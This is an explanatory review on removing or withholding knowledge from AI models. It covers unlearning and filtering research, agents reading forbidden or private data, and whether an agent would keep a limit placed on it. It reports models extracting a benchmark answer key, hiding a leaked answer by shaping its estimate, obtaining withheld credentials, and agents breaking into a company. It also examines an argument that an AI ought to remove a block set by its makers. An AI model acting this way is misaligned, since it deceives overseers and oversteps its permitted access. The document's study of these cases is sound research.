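Several results suggest that knowledge a model has apparently forgotten often returns. Before releasing a model, companies usually compress it by rounding its weights, a process called quantisation. Rounding can undo unlearning, as *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) confirms for weights stored in 4 bits. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change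 disappears. This can happen without anyone attacking the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge can return, and proposes a method that makes each change large enough to survive rounding.

Even if unlearning survives compression, the model may still hold the knowledge. A model that no longer answers where a woman was born might still answer which river flows through her birthplace. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested models with questions that require several steps of reasoning and with attempts to recover the forgotten facts. Facts leaked through alternative lines of reasoning and were often easy to recover, sometimes more easily with multi-step questions than with direct ones.

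### How long the ignorance lasts

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of text) to try to teach it what the developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on documents about the excluded subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

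The team does not consider 10,000 steps a very large number, since someone who can run a hundred can probably run many more. They think the shortage of suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions they used covered several subjects and had cost their creators more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. This obstacle would disappear if someone published a good collection.

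Two studies from 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They suspected that removing whole documents is too crude, because short passages can teach a model a lot. GPT-2, an earlier model, had picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. So they trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not. The classifier used the words on both sides of the token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In their most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

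The largest model trained in this way predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model would after 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both models scored around chance on two medical exams. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

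The results for fine-tuning were more mixed. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens each model needed before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, one trained with token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU, but one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering.

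Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same measure on models with up to about a billion weights. Their largest filtered model caught up after about 100,000 medical tokens, roughly one for every 200,000 tokens of its pretraining. They then combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. With suppression, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many. In their smallest model, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. Applying RMU to the largest filtered model after pretraining raised the number by half. Suppression made the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions, but less than token filtering did.

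The hundred thousand tokens can't be compared directly with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the studies measured different things. The medical studies measured how well a model predicts articles, and a model can probably learn their style and common phrases from a few examples without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to factual questions. Their models were also larger and had learned from far more text, so the unfiltered model was harder to match. Both studies that compared filtering with unlearning alone found filtering harder to undo, but they don't establish how much harder, and neither tested a model nearly as large as the leading ones.

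Several commercial developers had said by 2025 that they filter harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for other specific harms to future training.

If developers want a filtered model to refuse questions about the excluded subject, it must still recognise that subject. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could distinguish medical from other tokens almost as well as an unfiltered model. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think it learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. This partly solves the problem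 that an agent seems to need to know about a subject to avoid it. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers could not easily have them refuse questions about only one. The document-filtered model learned refusal badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Recovering knowledge by reading, inference and experiment

A model that lacks some knowledge may still be able to use it if given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore look up what it lacks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies online retrieval as a limit on what changes to training can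 guarantee.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail such questions even when they were given the answer. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. The team notes that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model adds less risk than its scores suggest. A company that runs its own model could use the effect by giving the model a database on the excluded subject only when a trusted user is asking.

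Inference is harder to control, because a filter removes statements about a subject but leaves indirect evidence. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) asked whether models can infer a censored fact from hints scattered across their training documents. In one experiment, a model learned the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. It could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning, although no training document had identified the city. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that models can also infer and describe the behaviour they are being trained to show.

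O'Brien and colleagues' models evidently did not reconstruct the missing biology, since they scored at chance on the harder test. A more capable model might reconstruct more from the same text, though how much also depends on which fact is missing. For example, a model that can add could work out that 333 is divisible by 3 even if every mention of 333 were deleted from its training data.

Some facts can't be worked out from anything the system has read, and have to come from new experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, therefore separates what a system can read with its initial access from what it gains by running experiments or by widening its access, for instance by hacking. He models research as choosing which hypothesis to test next. If a share r of the available hypotheses is productive, an agent with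 intelligence β, on a scale from 0 to 1, picks a productive one with probability

β + (1 − β) × r

With r at 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent is about five times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare productive hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took 100.

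Luuk concludes that withholding knowledge protects best where recovering it takes slow physical tests, and less well in purely digital fields. The conclusion depends on his assumption that intelligence improves only the choice of tests. A system that could replace a laboratory experiment with a calculation would avoid the delay.

A system trained only on simulated physics would know less about people than a filtered language model knows about medicine, because a simulation without people offers few hints about them, while the filtered model has read many documents that bear indirectly on medicine. But the physics system would start to learn about people as soon as it received human text, or even tasks designed for human purposes. To keep it ignorant, its developers would have to keep restricting what it could read, just as the developers of a filtered model have to restrict what it can search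 for.

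## What AI agents do when forbidden information is within reach

Developers can't remove from a model all the information that later tasks will forbid it to use. Many AI agents also have a search tool, a command line or access to somebody's accounts, so what they learn depends largely on where they look. Evidence about where they look comes from incidents that developers found while reviewing their own tests, and from experiments that count how often agents read more than they need for a task.

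### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test how well an AI model can find obscure facts through web search. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on the test in two set-ups. In one, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a coordinating agent without search tools delegated the research to subagents.

On two questions in the multi-agent runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, published by The Decoder, is the fullest account outside Anthropic. The model began with ordinary searches, which in one case used about 30 million tokens in twelve languages. After hundreds of failures, it began to suspect that the question had been written for a test because it was so specific. It went through the tests it knew of, identified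 BrowseComp and extracted the answers from a protected file. It confirmed one answer with a normal web search before submitting it, and submitted the other directly.

The model tried the same approach on 16 more questions but failed for technical reasons. In four cases, it abandoned its original search to look for the test and, as a result, never gave a usable answer.

In March 2026 Anthropic rechecked the results with a better detection method and corrected the scores. Its revised *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the changes.

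| Model and set-up | Flagged solutions | Old score | New score | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% | Removed the leaks and re-ran the questions; 8 were still correct |
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% | Marked the answers wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% | Removed the leaks and re-ran the questions; 5 were still correct |
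| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% | Marked the answers wrong |

The corrections are all smaller than one percentage point, but scores are a poor measure of how often a model tries to find the answers, because failed attempts don't raise the score. Opus 4.6 failed in 16 of its 18 attempts to find the answer key.

For Opus 4.6, the rate of flagged solutions was 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one. This difference may not mean that teams of agents are more prone to this, because Anthropic flagged similar numbers of Sonnet 4.6 solutions in the two set-ups (11 and 9). The single-agent figures may also be too low, since they count only cases that the earlier detection method had missed.

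No one had told the model not to look for the answer key. According to The Decoder, Anthropic doesn't classify the behaviour as a security problem because it had placed no restrictions on the search. Anthropic did keep a list of blocked web pages, but the list only prevented access to those pages and didn't instruct the model to avoid anything. The case is therefore evidence of how a model behaves when no rule forbids looking, not of disobedience.

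There is a case for a harsher view, since a human candidate would hardly need to be told that a protected answer key is off limits, and Anthropic's list of corrections refers to "cheating detection". But the task was to find hard-to-find information online, and the key was online. At the least, the two cases show that designers can't rely on a model to follow a limit they thought too obvious to write down.

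### An answer seen by accident

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case with an explicit rule. An early version of the model had to estimate a quantity, and its instructions told it not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a broader search than it intended, and the answer appeared in the results. The model didn't mention this, and it took care that its submission would not look suspiciously good.

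Anthropic gives two accounts, probably of the same episode, of a model shaping its submission to hide what it knew. The accounts don't quite match. In the shorter one, the model went on to solve the problem independently and reasoned that its final answer must not be too accurate. In the longer one, it submitted the leaked figure but widened the uncertainty around it so the range would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

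Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity for patterns they had linked to particular concepts. None of the worrying patterns was active when the model wrote the overly broad search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Once the answer had appeared, patterns linked to cheating and to having privileged information became strongly active. Patterns linked to avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the range. These labels are the researchers' interpretations and could be wrong. The model's written reasoning is stronger evidence because the purpose is explicit there.

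In several cases, early versions also searched for and obtained passwords or similar credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and for the system that stores source code. Occasionally they did this after being warned not to work around the obstacle.

Such concealment was rare. Anthropic reports that in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions appeared to recognise an action as forbidden and then hid it. Automated monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version. However, it says the broader tendency towards reckless actions does not appear to be "completely absent", and that the final model still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes situations.

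These rates are weak evidence of what a model will do once it has seen a forbidden answer, because hardly any sessions contain one. If one session in 10,000 exposed a model to something it was told not to read, a cover-up rate of one in a million sessions would mean a cover-up in 1% of those exposed sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate may be higher where there is more opportunity. The rates also leave out any cover-ups that monitoring fails to detect.

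Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, rather than pursuing a hidden goal of their own. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

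Training may contribute to such behaviour. Anthropic took records of sessions in which a model had misbehaved and cut them off just before the misconduct. It then had the final version of Mythos Preview and the version from straight after pretraining continue each one. The final version cheated on tasks more often, although it was somewhat less likely to deceive or conceal. The comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier version had never learned to act as an assistant and it is hard to know what would count as normal behaviour for it. But the result fits the general point that an agent rewarded for results benefits from looking at forbidden information.

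### What to do with knowledge that cannot be unlearned

A rule against reading certain records does not cover what an agent should do after reading them by mistake. Anthropic's criticism of the early model implies that the model should have flagged the leak and declined to give an estimate. It could also have passed the task to someone who had not seen the answer.

Carrying on without disclosing the leak is a bad choice even for an agent that sincerely tries to ignore what it saw. Suppose that three defensible methods give estimates of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.92, and the agent has seen that the true figure is 0.917. If it picks the third method, it may be doing so because that estimate is closest to the true figure. If it picks the second to avoid suspicion, it is still using the leaked figure. No choice it makes is clearly independent of the leak, and readers of the submission can't tell what happened.

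Disclosing that it saw forbidden information takes an agent little effort and lets whoever set the task decide how much the result is still worth. The agent may not be able to judge this well itself, because it may not know why the information was excluded. Its report should explain what kind of information it saw and how, but leave out the information itself, just as a report about an exposed password should leave out the password. The agent should send the report to someone who is allowed to know the answer. Similarly, a trial assessor who accidentally learns a patient's treatment should tell the trial office, not the colleague who may have to replace her.

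Disclosure doesn't make the estimate independent again. Declining to answer protects the measurement but leaves the task undone. This hardly matters for one question in a long exam. It matters more if, say, a bank wants a second valuation of a building to compare with one it already has. An agent that has seen the first valuation should not produce the second, but the bank still needs it.

Handing the task over solves this, and AI systems can do so much more easily than people. A human assessor cannot choose to forget the allocation, and a small trial may have nobody to replace her. What an AI agent has just read is usually stored only in the text of its current session, so the same model can start again in a new session without it. Anthropic did much the same with BrowseComp when it removed the leaks and reran the 11 flagged questions. Opus 4.6 still answered 8 correctly, so it had not needed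 the leaks for most of them.

The new session has to be fully separate from the first, because the first agent's notes, saved files and unfinished code may contain the figure or depend on it. Even a helpful remark such as "the third method works best" would reveal much of it. Somebody also has to fix whatever exposed the answer, or the second agent may run the same search.

An agent, like an exam candidate, has a reason to admit seeing a leaked answer only if admitting it leaves the agent better off than hiding it. If the question is re-run after an admission, the agent loses little, because a model that can find the answer properly will usually still get the marks. Marking the answer wrong, as Anthropic did in the single-agent BrowseComp runs, takes those marks away.

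### How designers write the limit

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) set such a limit explicitly in *SpecFirst*. They gave AI agents a working program with its documentation and asked them to write a new program that behaves the same way. The tasks come from ProgramBench, a set of 200 real programs that includes the widely used database SQLite. Nearly 250,000 hidden tests check whether the copies behave like the originals. An agent may run the original but not read its code, because it must not learn how the original works inside. The limit has five parts.

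1. The prompt forbids the agent to obtain the original source code, and forbids tools that expose the inner workings of a program.
2. The agent may use the program only through its normal interface, by typing the commands and input that an ordinary user would.
3. Each run takes place in an isolated environment with no network connection.
4. An automated judge searches the agent's command history for breaches.
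5. If the judge detects any breach, it disqualifies the run, which scores zero.

The second part specifies what is permitted, so it also rules out methods that nobody thought to list. The third makes the ban on downloading source code almost unnecessary, since the agent can't reach the sites that have it. But the program itself has to be on the machine for the agent to run it, so nothing physically stops the agent from examining it with forbidden tools. The written rule and the judge matter most for preventing that.

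Chen and colleagues also divided the work between two agents. The first experimented with the program and described its behaviour. The second, in a fresh session, received the description but not the first agent's reasoning or records, and wrote the new program. The division was meant to produce better programs, and with the strongest model, GPT-5.5, the average share of tests passed rose from 59.0% to 65.1%. The same arrangement could be used to hand over a task after a leak, if somebody checked the description for traces of the answer.

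The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen some of their code in training, and a judge that reads commands can't detect what a model remembers. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the enforcement ensures that everything in the description comes from observing the program. The comparison between the two procedures suffers less, because each model worked both with and without the separate description and had the same memory either way. Accidental breaches also score zero.

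Designers can't cut the network connection if the test requires web search. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic blocked a list of web pages and had another model read every transcript for signs that an answer had come from a page discussing the exam. Staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the confirmed cases wrong. An improved procedure later found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

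A reviewer also has to decide what counts as a leak. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- The search results include addresses that reveal the name of the test or the number of the question.
- The agent finds material from which somebody wrote the question, such as the original article.
- The agent finds a page that contains both the question and its answer.

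The third level invalidates any test. Whether the second does depends on the test's purpose. In a reasoning test, the original article may let the agent skip the reasoning, but in BrowseComp the task is to find an obscure page with the relevant facts. Results at the first level don't reveal the answer, but the agent learns from them that it is being tested and may learn where to look next.

### Reading personal data that a task does not need

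Agents that work with somebody's files or accounts face a more ordinary version of the problem. For example, a person who asks for one fact from a medical record has not asked the agent to read the rest. Most research on privacy in AI agents has measured what agents disclose, but two studies from 2026 measured what they acquire.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 invented cases. In one, the agent needed two of a patient's laboratory results and could request either those two fields alone or her complete record, which also contained her home address and national identity number. The team decided beforehand what information each task needed, counting an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Every case could be completed using only the necessary information.

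This definition excludes information that is useful only for confirmation. In another case, a user asks for a scholarship report, which is a text document. A spreadsheet with almost the same name also contains details of a student's psychiatric treatment. An agent that opens the spreadsheet has therefore read too much, even if it did so only to double-check the report.

All ten agents acquired unnecessary personal data, at rates ranging from 6.8% of cases for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks tended to acquire more (rank correlation 0.82), perhaps partly because weak agents often fail before they reach the data. But capable agents don't have to acquire so much. GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.7% against 86.5%) and acquired unnecessary data in only 20.6% of cases.

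Telling the agents to respect privacy helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues gave five of them an instruction that covered the kinds of excess the study measured. The rate of excess fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, leaving 57% to 76% of the original rate. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of where an agent looks for a fact it does need. Suppose an agent must book a taxi from an airport but doesn't know the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details. All three give the same answer. The team wrote 55 tasks of this kind and tested five models with public weights, running each model 3,300 times in each condition.

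With no guidance about privacy, the agents opened the confidential source in 30% of runs on average, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. An agent that picked a source at random would open the confidential one a third of the time, or half the time if it could not ask the user. As a group, the agents therefore seem to have treated a public page and a private account nearly alike.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seemed to be an exception to the average. It opened the confidential source in only 10% of runs, mostly because it asked the user instead. When the user couldn't reply, its rate rose to 42%, close to that of the other models. Telling the agents that a task was urgent didn't change the average, but they got their answers immediately in every condition, so asking didn't slow them down.

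Guidance worked best when the agents received both a reason to avoid the confidential source and a way to recognise it:

| Guidance | Runs that opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 28.9% |
| A label showing how intrusive each source is | 22.7% |
| Both | 15% |

Together, the label and the instruction produced a reduction nearly twice the sum of their separate reductions. Biéchy and colleagues can't tell whether the models became better at recognising confidential sources or gave confidentiality more weight. Even with both, the agents opened the private account unnecessarily in about one run in seven.

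A warning inside a document comes too late to stop an agent from reading the document. Some of the PrivacyPeek cases had such warnings embedded in the sensitive text. GPT-5.1's reasoning mentioned the warnings, but it acquired the data anyway. Five of the ten agents were more likely to reveal the information afterwards in these cases than in the others. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a warning can draw attention to what it protects. But they didn't test the same cases with and without a warning, so other differences between the cases may explain the result.

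### Acquiring and disclosing

An agent that reads a whole medical record and tells nobody would get a perfect score in a study of what agents disclose. An agent can also pass on too much even if it acquired only what its user gave it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) measured this oversharing by examining the requests agents send to other software. The average request contained 5.9 sensitive items, of which about 3.7 were unnecessary, and the figures were nearly the same for all four models tested. Agents included medical details in requests about travel, work and money. *AgentRaft* (2026) uses a similar standard, under which an agent exposes too much if it sends data that the user didn't ask it to send and the task doesn't require.

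*ToolMinimize* removes unnecessary items from a request before the agent sends it. This helps prevent disclosure but does not change what the agent has already read. Clearing the agent's session can also stop the information from coming out later, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can't undo the acquisition. A fresh session can therefore make an exam question usable again, but it does not restore the privacy of someone whose records an agent has read.

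Zhang and colleagues measured disclosure separately. After each task, they took away the agent's tools and asked it a question about the sensitive information. Agents revealed it in 17% to 58% of cases. These figures don't show how often agents acquired the information, because in an average of 13% of cases an agent revealed it although the team had not detected any unnecessary reading. In 18.5% of the cases where GPT-5.1 had read too much, it revealed nothing in its answer or when questioned.

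To prevent acquisition, a control has to act before the data reaches the agent. This is easy for the laboratory results, because the hospital could give the agent a tool that returns only those two fields. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes purpose-based access control, a more general approach that database designers have long worked on. The system records why each piece of data was collected and checks every request against that purpose. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, which puts a separate filter between the user's data and the agent to let through only what the task requires.

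Each of these controls depends on knowing what the task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists working out which data an ordinary-language request needs as an unsolved problem. If a patient asks an agent to find out why her insurer rejected a claim, the reason could be a wrong date, an expired policy or an earlier diagnosis. A filter that allows access to few records may withhold the one that explains the rejection, while a more permissive filter lets the agent read her medical history just to find a wrong date. The agent could avoid both problems by asking her before it opens each further record, but this would interrupt her every time.

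## Whether an agent would keep the limit, and when it should not

Filters and permissions limit an agent from outside. An agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor could remove a limit on itself, so the limit will last only if the agent chooses to keep it.

### Keeping a limit when free to drop it

A property of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent, given a choice of how to change its own code or build a successor, would build only agents with the same property. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would not give itself a different goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. This example shows that a reflectively stable property need not be a good one. *Preference stability* gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the murders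 and objects to them now.

A property is merely reflectively consistent if the agent would approve of a successor that shares it but might also approve of one that lacks it. Yudkowsky's example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option with a high enough expected utility. Suppose a satisficer taking an exam accepts any option expected to earn at least 6 marks out of 10, and its developers have given it a rule against reading the answer key. It expects 6 marks from its own reasoning, so it would accept a successor with the same rule. It would also accept a successor without the rule, which would get 10 marks. An agent that wanted as many marks as possible would drop the rule at the first opportunity.

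### A danger that depends on the agent's own thinking

The LessWrong post on epistemic exclusion argues that even an AI with good values would remove a ban on thinking about distant superintelligences. These are AIs far more capable than humans, and they might exist elsewhere in the universe. *Probable environment hacking*, a 2016 wiki entry, explains why such a ban might be useful.

1. A local AI tries to do what its programmers want. It identifies them by reasoning about what causes its inputs, such as keystrokes.
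2. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of this AI, with inputs that look the same from the inside.
3. The local AI can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. If it expects 999 copies for each original and has no other evidence, it gives a probability of only 0.1% to being the original.
4. It concludes that the superintelligence is probably the cause of the keystrokes. The superintelligence can then influence what the AI does by choosing what the simulated programmers want.

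The attack requires no communication between the local AI and the distant superintelligence. The harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, and the superintelligence would rather not run the simulations it wants the AI to expect. The attack works only if the AI reasons about the causes of what it senses, has goals that depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, and expects distant superintelligences to care what happens here and to choose as though their choices controlled other agents' predictions of them.

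The entry recommends that an AI not think about distant superintelligences at all unless it is fully autonomous. It also mentions other safeguards, such as an alarm that sounds when the AI starts to imagine a superintelligence planning to hack it. Some people have proposed using the same idea to protect humanity by making a hostile AI suspect that it is in a simulation and had better spare human lives. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces that proposal to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson.

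All this is speculative, but an agent would benefit from its own ignorance here. A blackmail victim who never opens letters is safe only if the blackmailer knows this, but an AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences is safe from this attack whether or not they know, because the attack can reach it only through those thoughts.

### The argument from suspicion

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI built for one small task, such as producing two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. Its makers have given it values that leave humanity unharmed and have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. But it has improved itself, and they no longer understand its design in detail. It then reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an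 opponent whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth.

1. The AI cares about its real makers, so it needs to know that the people it deals with are who they seem to be.
2. People take each other's humanity partly on trust, because they are alike. The AI is not like them, so it has to check.
3. While checking, it notices that it can't think about distant superintelligences in relation to its own values.
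4. The block looks like a precaution by its makers. But if a superintelligence had already taken control of the AI and was posing as its makers, it would want the same block.
5. The AI can't rule this out while the block is in place.
6. Leaving an impostor's block in place would betray the real makers, so the AI has a moral duty to remove the block.
7. It is intelligent enough to do so.

If this is right, the work on the block was wasted, and the AI's safety depends on whether its later thinking changes its other values. The post therefore recommends making the AI able to resist such manipulation, but offers no method. It also argues that the problem will probably recur, since almost any AI of this kind would have reason to think about distant superintelligences.

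The post acknowledges that it has only one scenario and that generalising from it invites obvious objections. But some of the scenario's details don't matter much. Even an agent that has never read science fiction could wonder whether its operator or a hacker wrote an unexplained restriction in its instructions.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI has to think about distant superintelligences to suspect them of installing the block. The scenario therefore needs a block that is strong enough for the AI to notice but too weak to prevent the forbidden thought. An AI that had no interest in the subject might never notice anything missing. The argument could avoid this difficulty if the AI suspected only some unspecified enemy, but then it would be less clear why this particular block was suspicious.

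The step from suspicion to duty also leaves out probabilities. Suppose the AI initially sees a 1% chance that an impostor controls it, and thinks an impostor would install such a block 90% of the time and genuine makers 50% of the time. Finding the block then raises the chance of an impostor only to about 1.8%. If serving an impostor is a loss of 100, the expected loss from keeping the block is about 1.8. But if the makers are genuine, removing the block exposes the AI to the attack they feared. If that attack would succeed 10% of the time, with the same loss of 100, the expected loss from removing the block is about 9.8, even if removing it would completely free the AI from any impostor.

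With these figures, the AI should keep the block unless it thinks the attack has less than about a 1.8% chance of success. Other figures would give a different answer, so the argument doesn't establish a general duty to remove such blocks. An enemy might also want the AI to have this suspicion, because a superintelligence that has not yet influenced the AI can do so only if the AI starts thinking about it.

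### Telling the agent why

The makers could tell the AI about the block in advance and explain the reason for it, so that the AI doesn't later discover the unexplained gap in its thinking that prompts the suspicion in the post. An impostor could send the same explanation. If the threat is an ordinary hacker, the makers can sign their message with a cryptographic key that the hacker doesn't have. A signature doesn't help against an adversary that simulates everything the AI perceives, including the signature. Removing the block wouldn't let the AI verify who sent the message either, because any further evidence about the makers would come from the same simulation.

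An explanation also lets the AI judge whether the limit is a good idea, whoever imposed it. If thinking about distant superintelligences would give them influence over the AI, the AI has a reason to avoid the subject even if it is unsure who its makers are. But the explanation has to mention the subject, so an AI that understands it has already thought about distant superintelligences a little, and the makers have to hope that this general knowledge is harmless.

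A limit is more likely to last if the agent endorses it, because the agent would then build the same limit into a successor. How long it lasts depends on why the agent endorses it. *a system which needs a protected epistemic layer* describes an AI that becomes intelligent enough to see why it should be cautious about changing how it forms beliefs. A much more intelligent AI might find better ways to organise itself, some of which involve giving itself false beliefs. The page describes this outcome as acceptable because such an AI would still know to be cautious.

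Similarly, an AI that avoids thinking about distant superintelligences only to protect itself would stop avoiding them once it was confident, perhaps wrongly, that it could think about them safely. An agent that cares about a householder's privacy for its own sake is more like Gandhi. A safer or easier way of looking into her basement would not tempt it, because it objects to the looking itself.

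A comment on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* suggests building a system that wants to defer to human judgement rather than one with fixed settings. Such a system would keep a limit for as long as the people responsible wanted it to. If it became suspicious, it would ask them before changing anything. It would still have to know whose judgement to follow, so an impostor could exploit it, but outside the simulation scenario people can usually prove who they are.

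### Ignorance as an excuse

Some agents are too willing to stay ignorant. An agent benefits from not finding out a fact if knowing it would oblige the agent to do something burdensome or expose it to blame. Avoiding the fact for that reason is wilful ignorance if the agent had a duty to find out.

*United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerns a man who drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said that a stranger had approached him and a friend in a Tijuana bar, asked whether they wanted to buy marijuana, and offered them $100 to drive a car across the border. He testified that he didn't know the drugs were there. There was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had good reason to guess what was in it, but deliberately avoided finding out so that he would not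 be responsible if officers discovered the drugs.

The crime required Jewell to act "knowingly". The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if he was not aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily count as knowing things they are not certain of. Requiring certainty would also have given drug couriers an easy defence, because many could truthfully say they had never looked.

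Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, objected in his dissent that deliberately avoiding the truth is not culpable by itself. In his example, a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home without finding out what is inside, and he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy also thought the judge should have told the jury that it could not convict Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs in the car.

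The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now lets a jury infer knowledge only if the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. The jury may not infer knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was merely negligent, careless or foolish.

An assessor in a blinded trial can meet both parts of this test. She may be 90% sure that a patient had the new treatment and take care not to confirm it. But she has done nothing wrong, because knowing would not give her a duty to act differently towards the patient. At most, she would have to hand the assessment to someone else. Jewell, by contrast, would have had to refuse to drive the car if he had known what was in it, and he avoided looking so that he could carry on.

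### One click away

Kuang, Dana and Weber (2007) tested whether people use ignorance as an excuse in ordinary choices about money, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. Spiekermann (2013) describes the experiment in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. One participant, the chooser, picks option A or B, and an anonymous receiver has to accept the result. In the basic version, the chooser sees the payoffs of game 1 below. In the other version, the chooser knows that games 1 and 2 are equally likely, and can click a button to find out which one is being played, at no cost.

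| | Option A: chooser / receiver | Option B: chooser / receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | $6 / $1 | $5 / $5 |
| Game 2 | $6 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The chooser always gets a dollar more from A, so the button reveals only what happens to the receiver. When choosers could see that they were in game 1, 74% gave up the dollar and chose B. When they had to click to find out, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took A. So about 38% of all choosers took the extra dollar without looking, although only 26% took it when they could see the consequences. Among those who clicked and found they were in game 1, 25% chose A.

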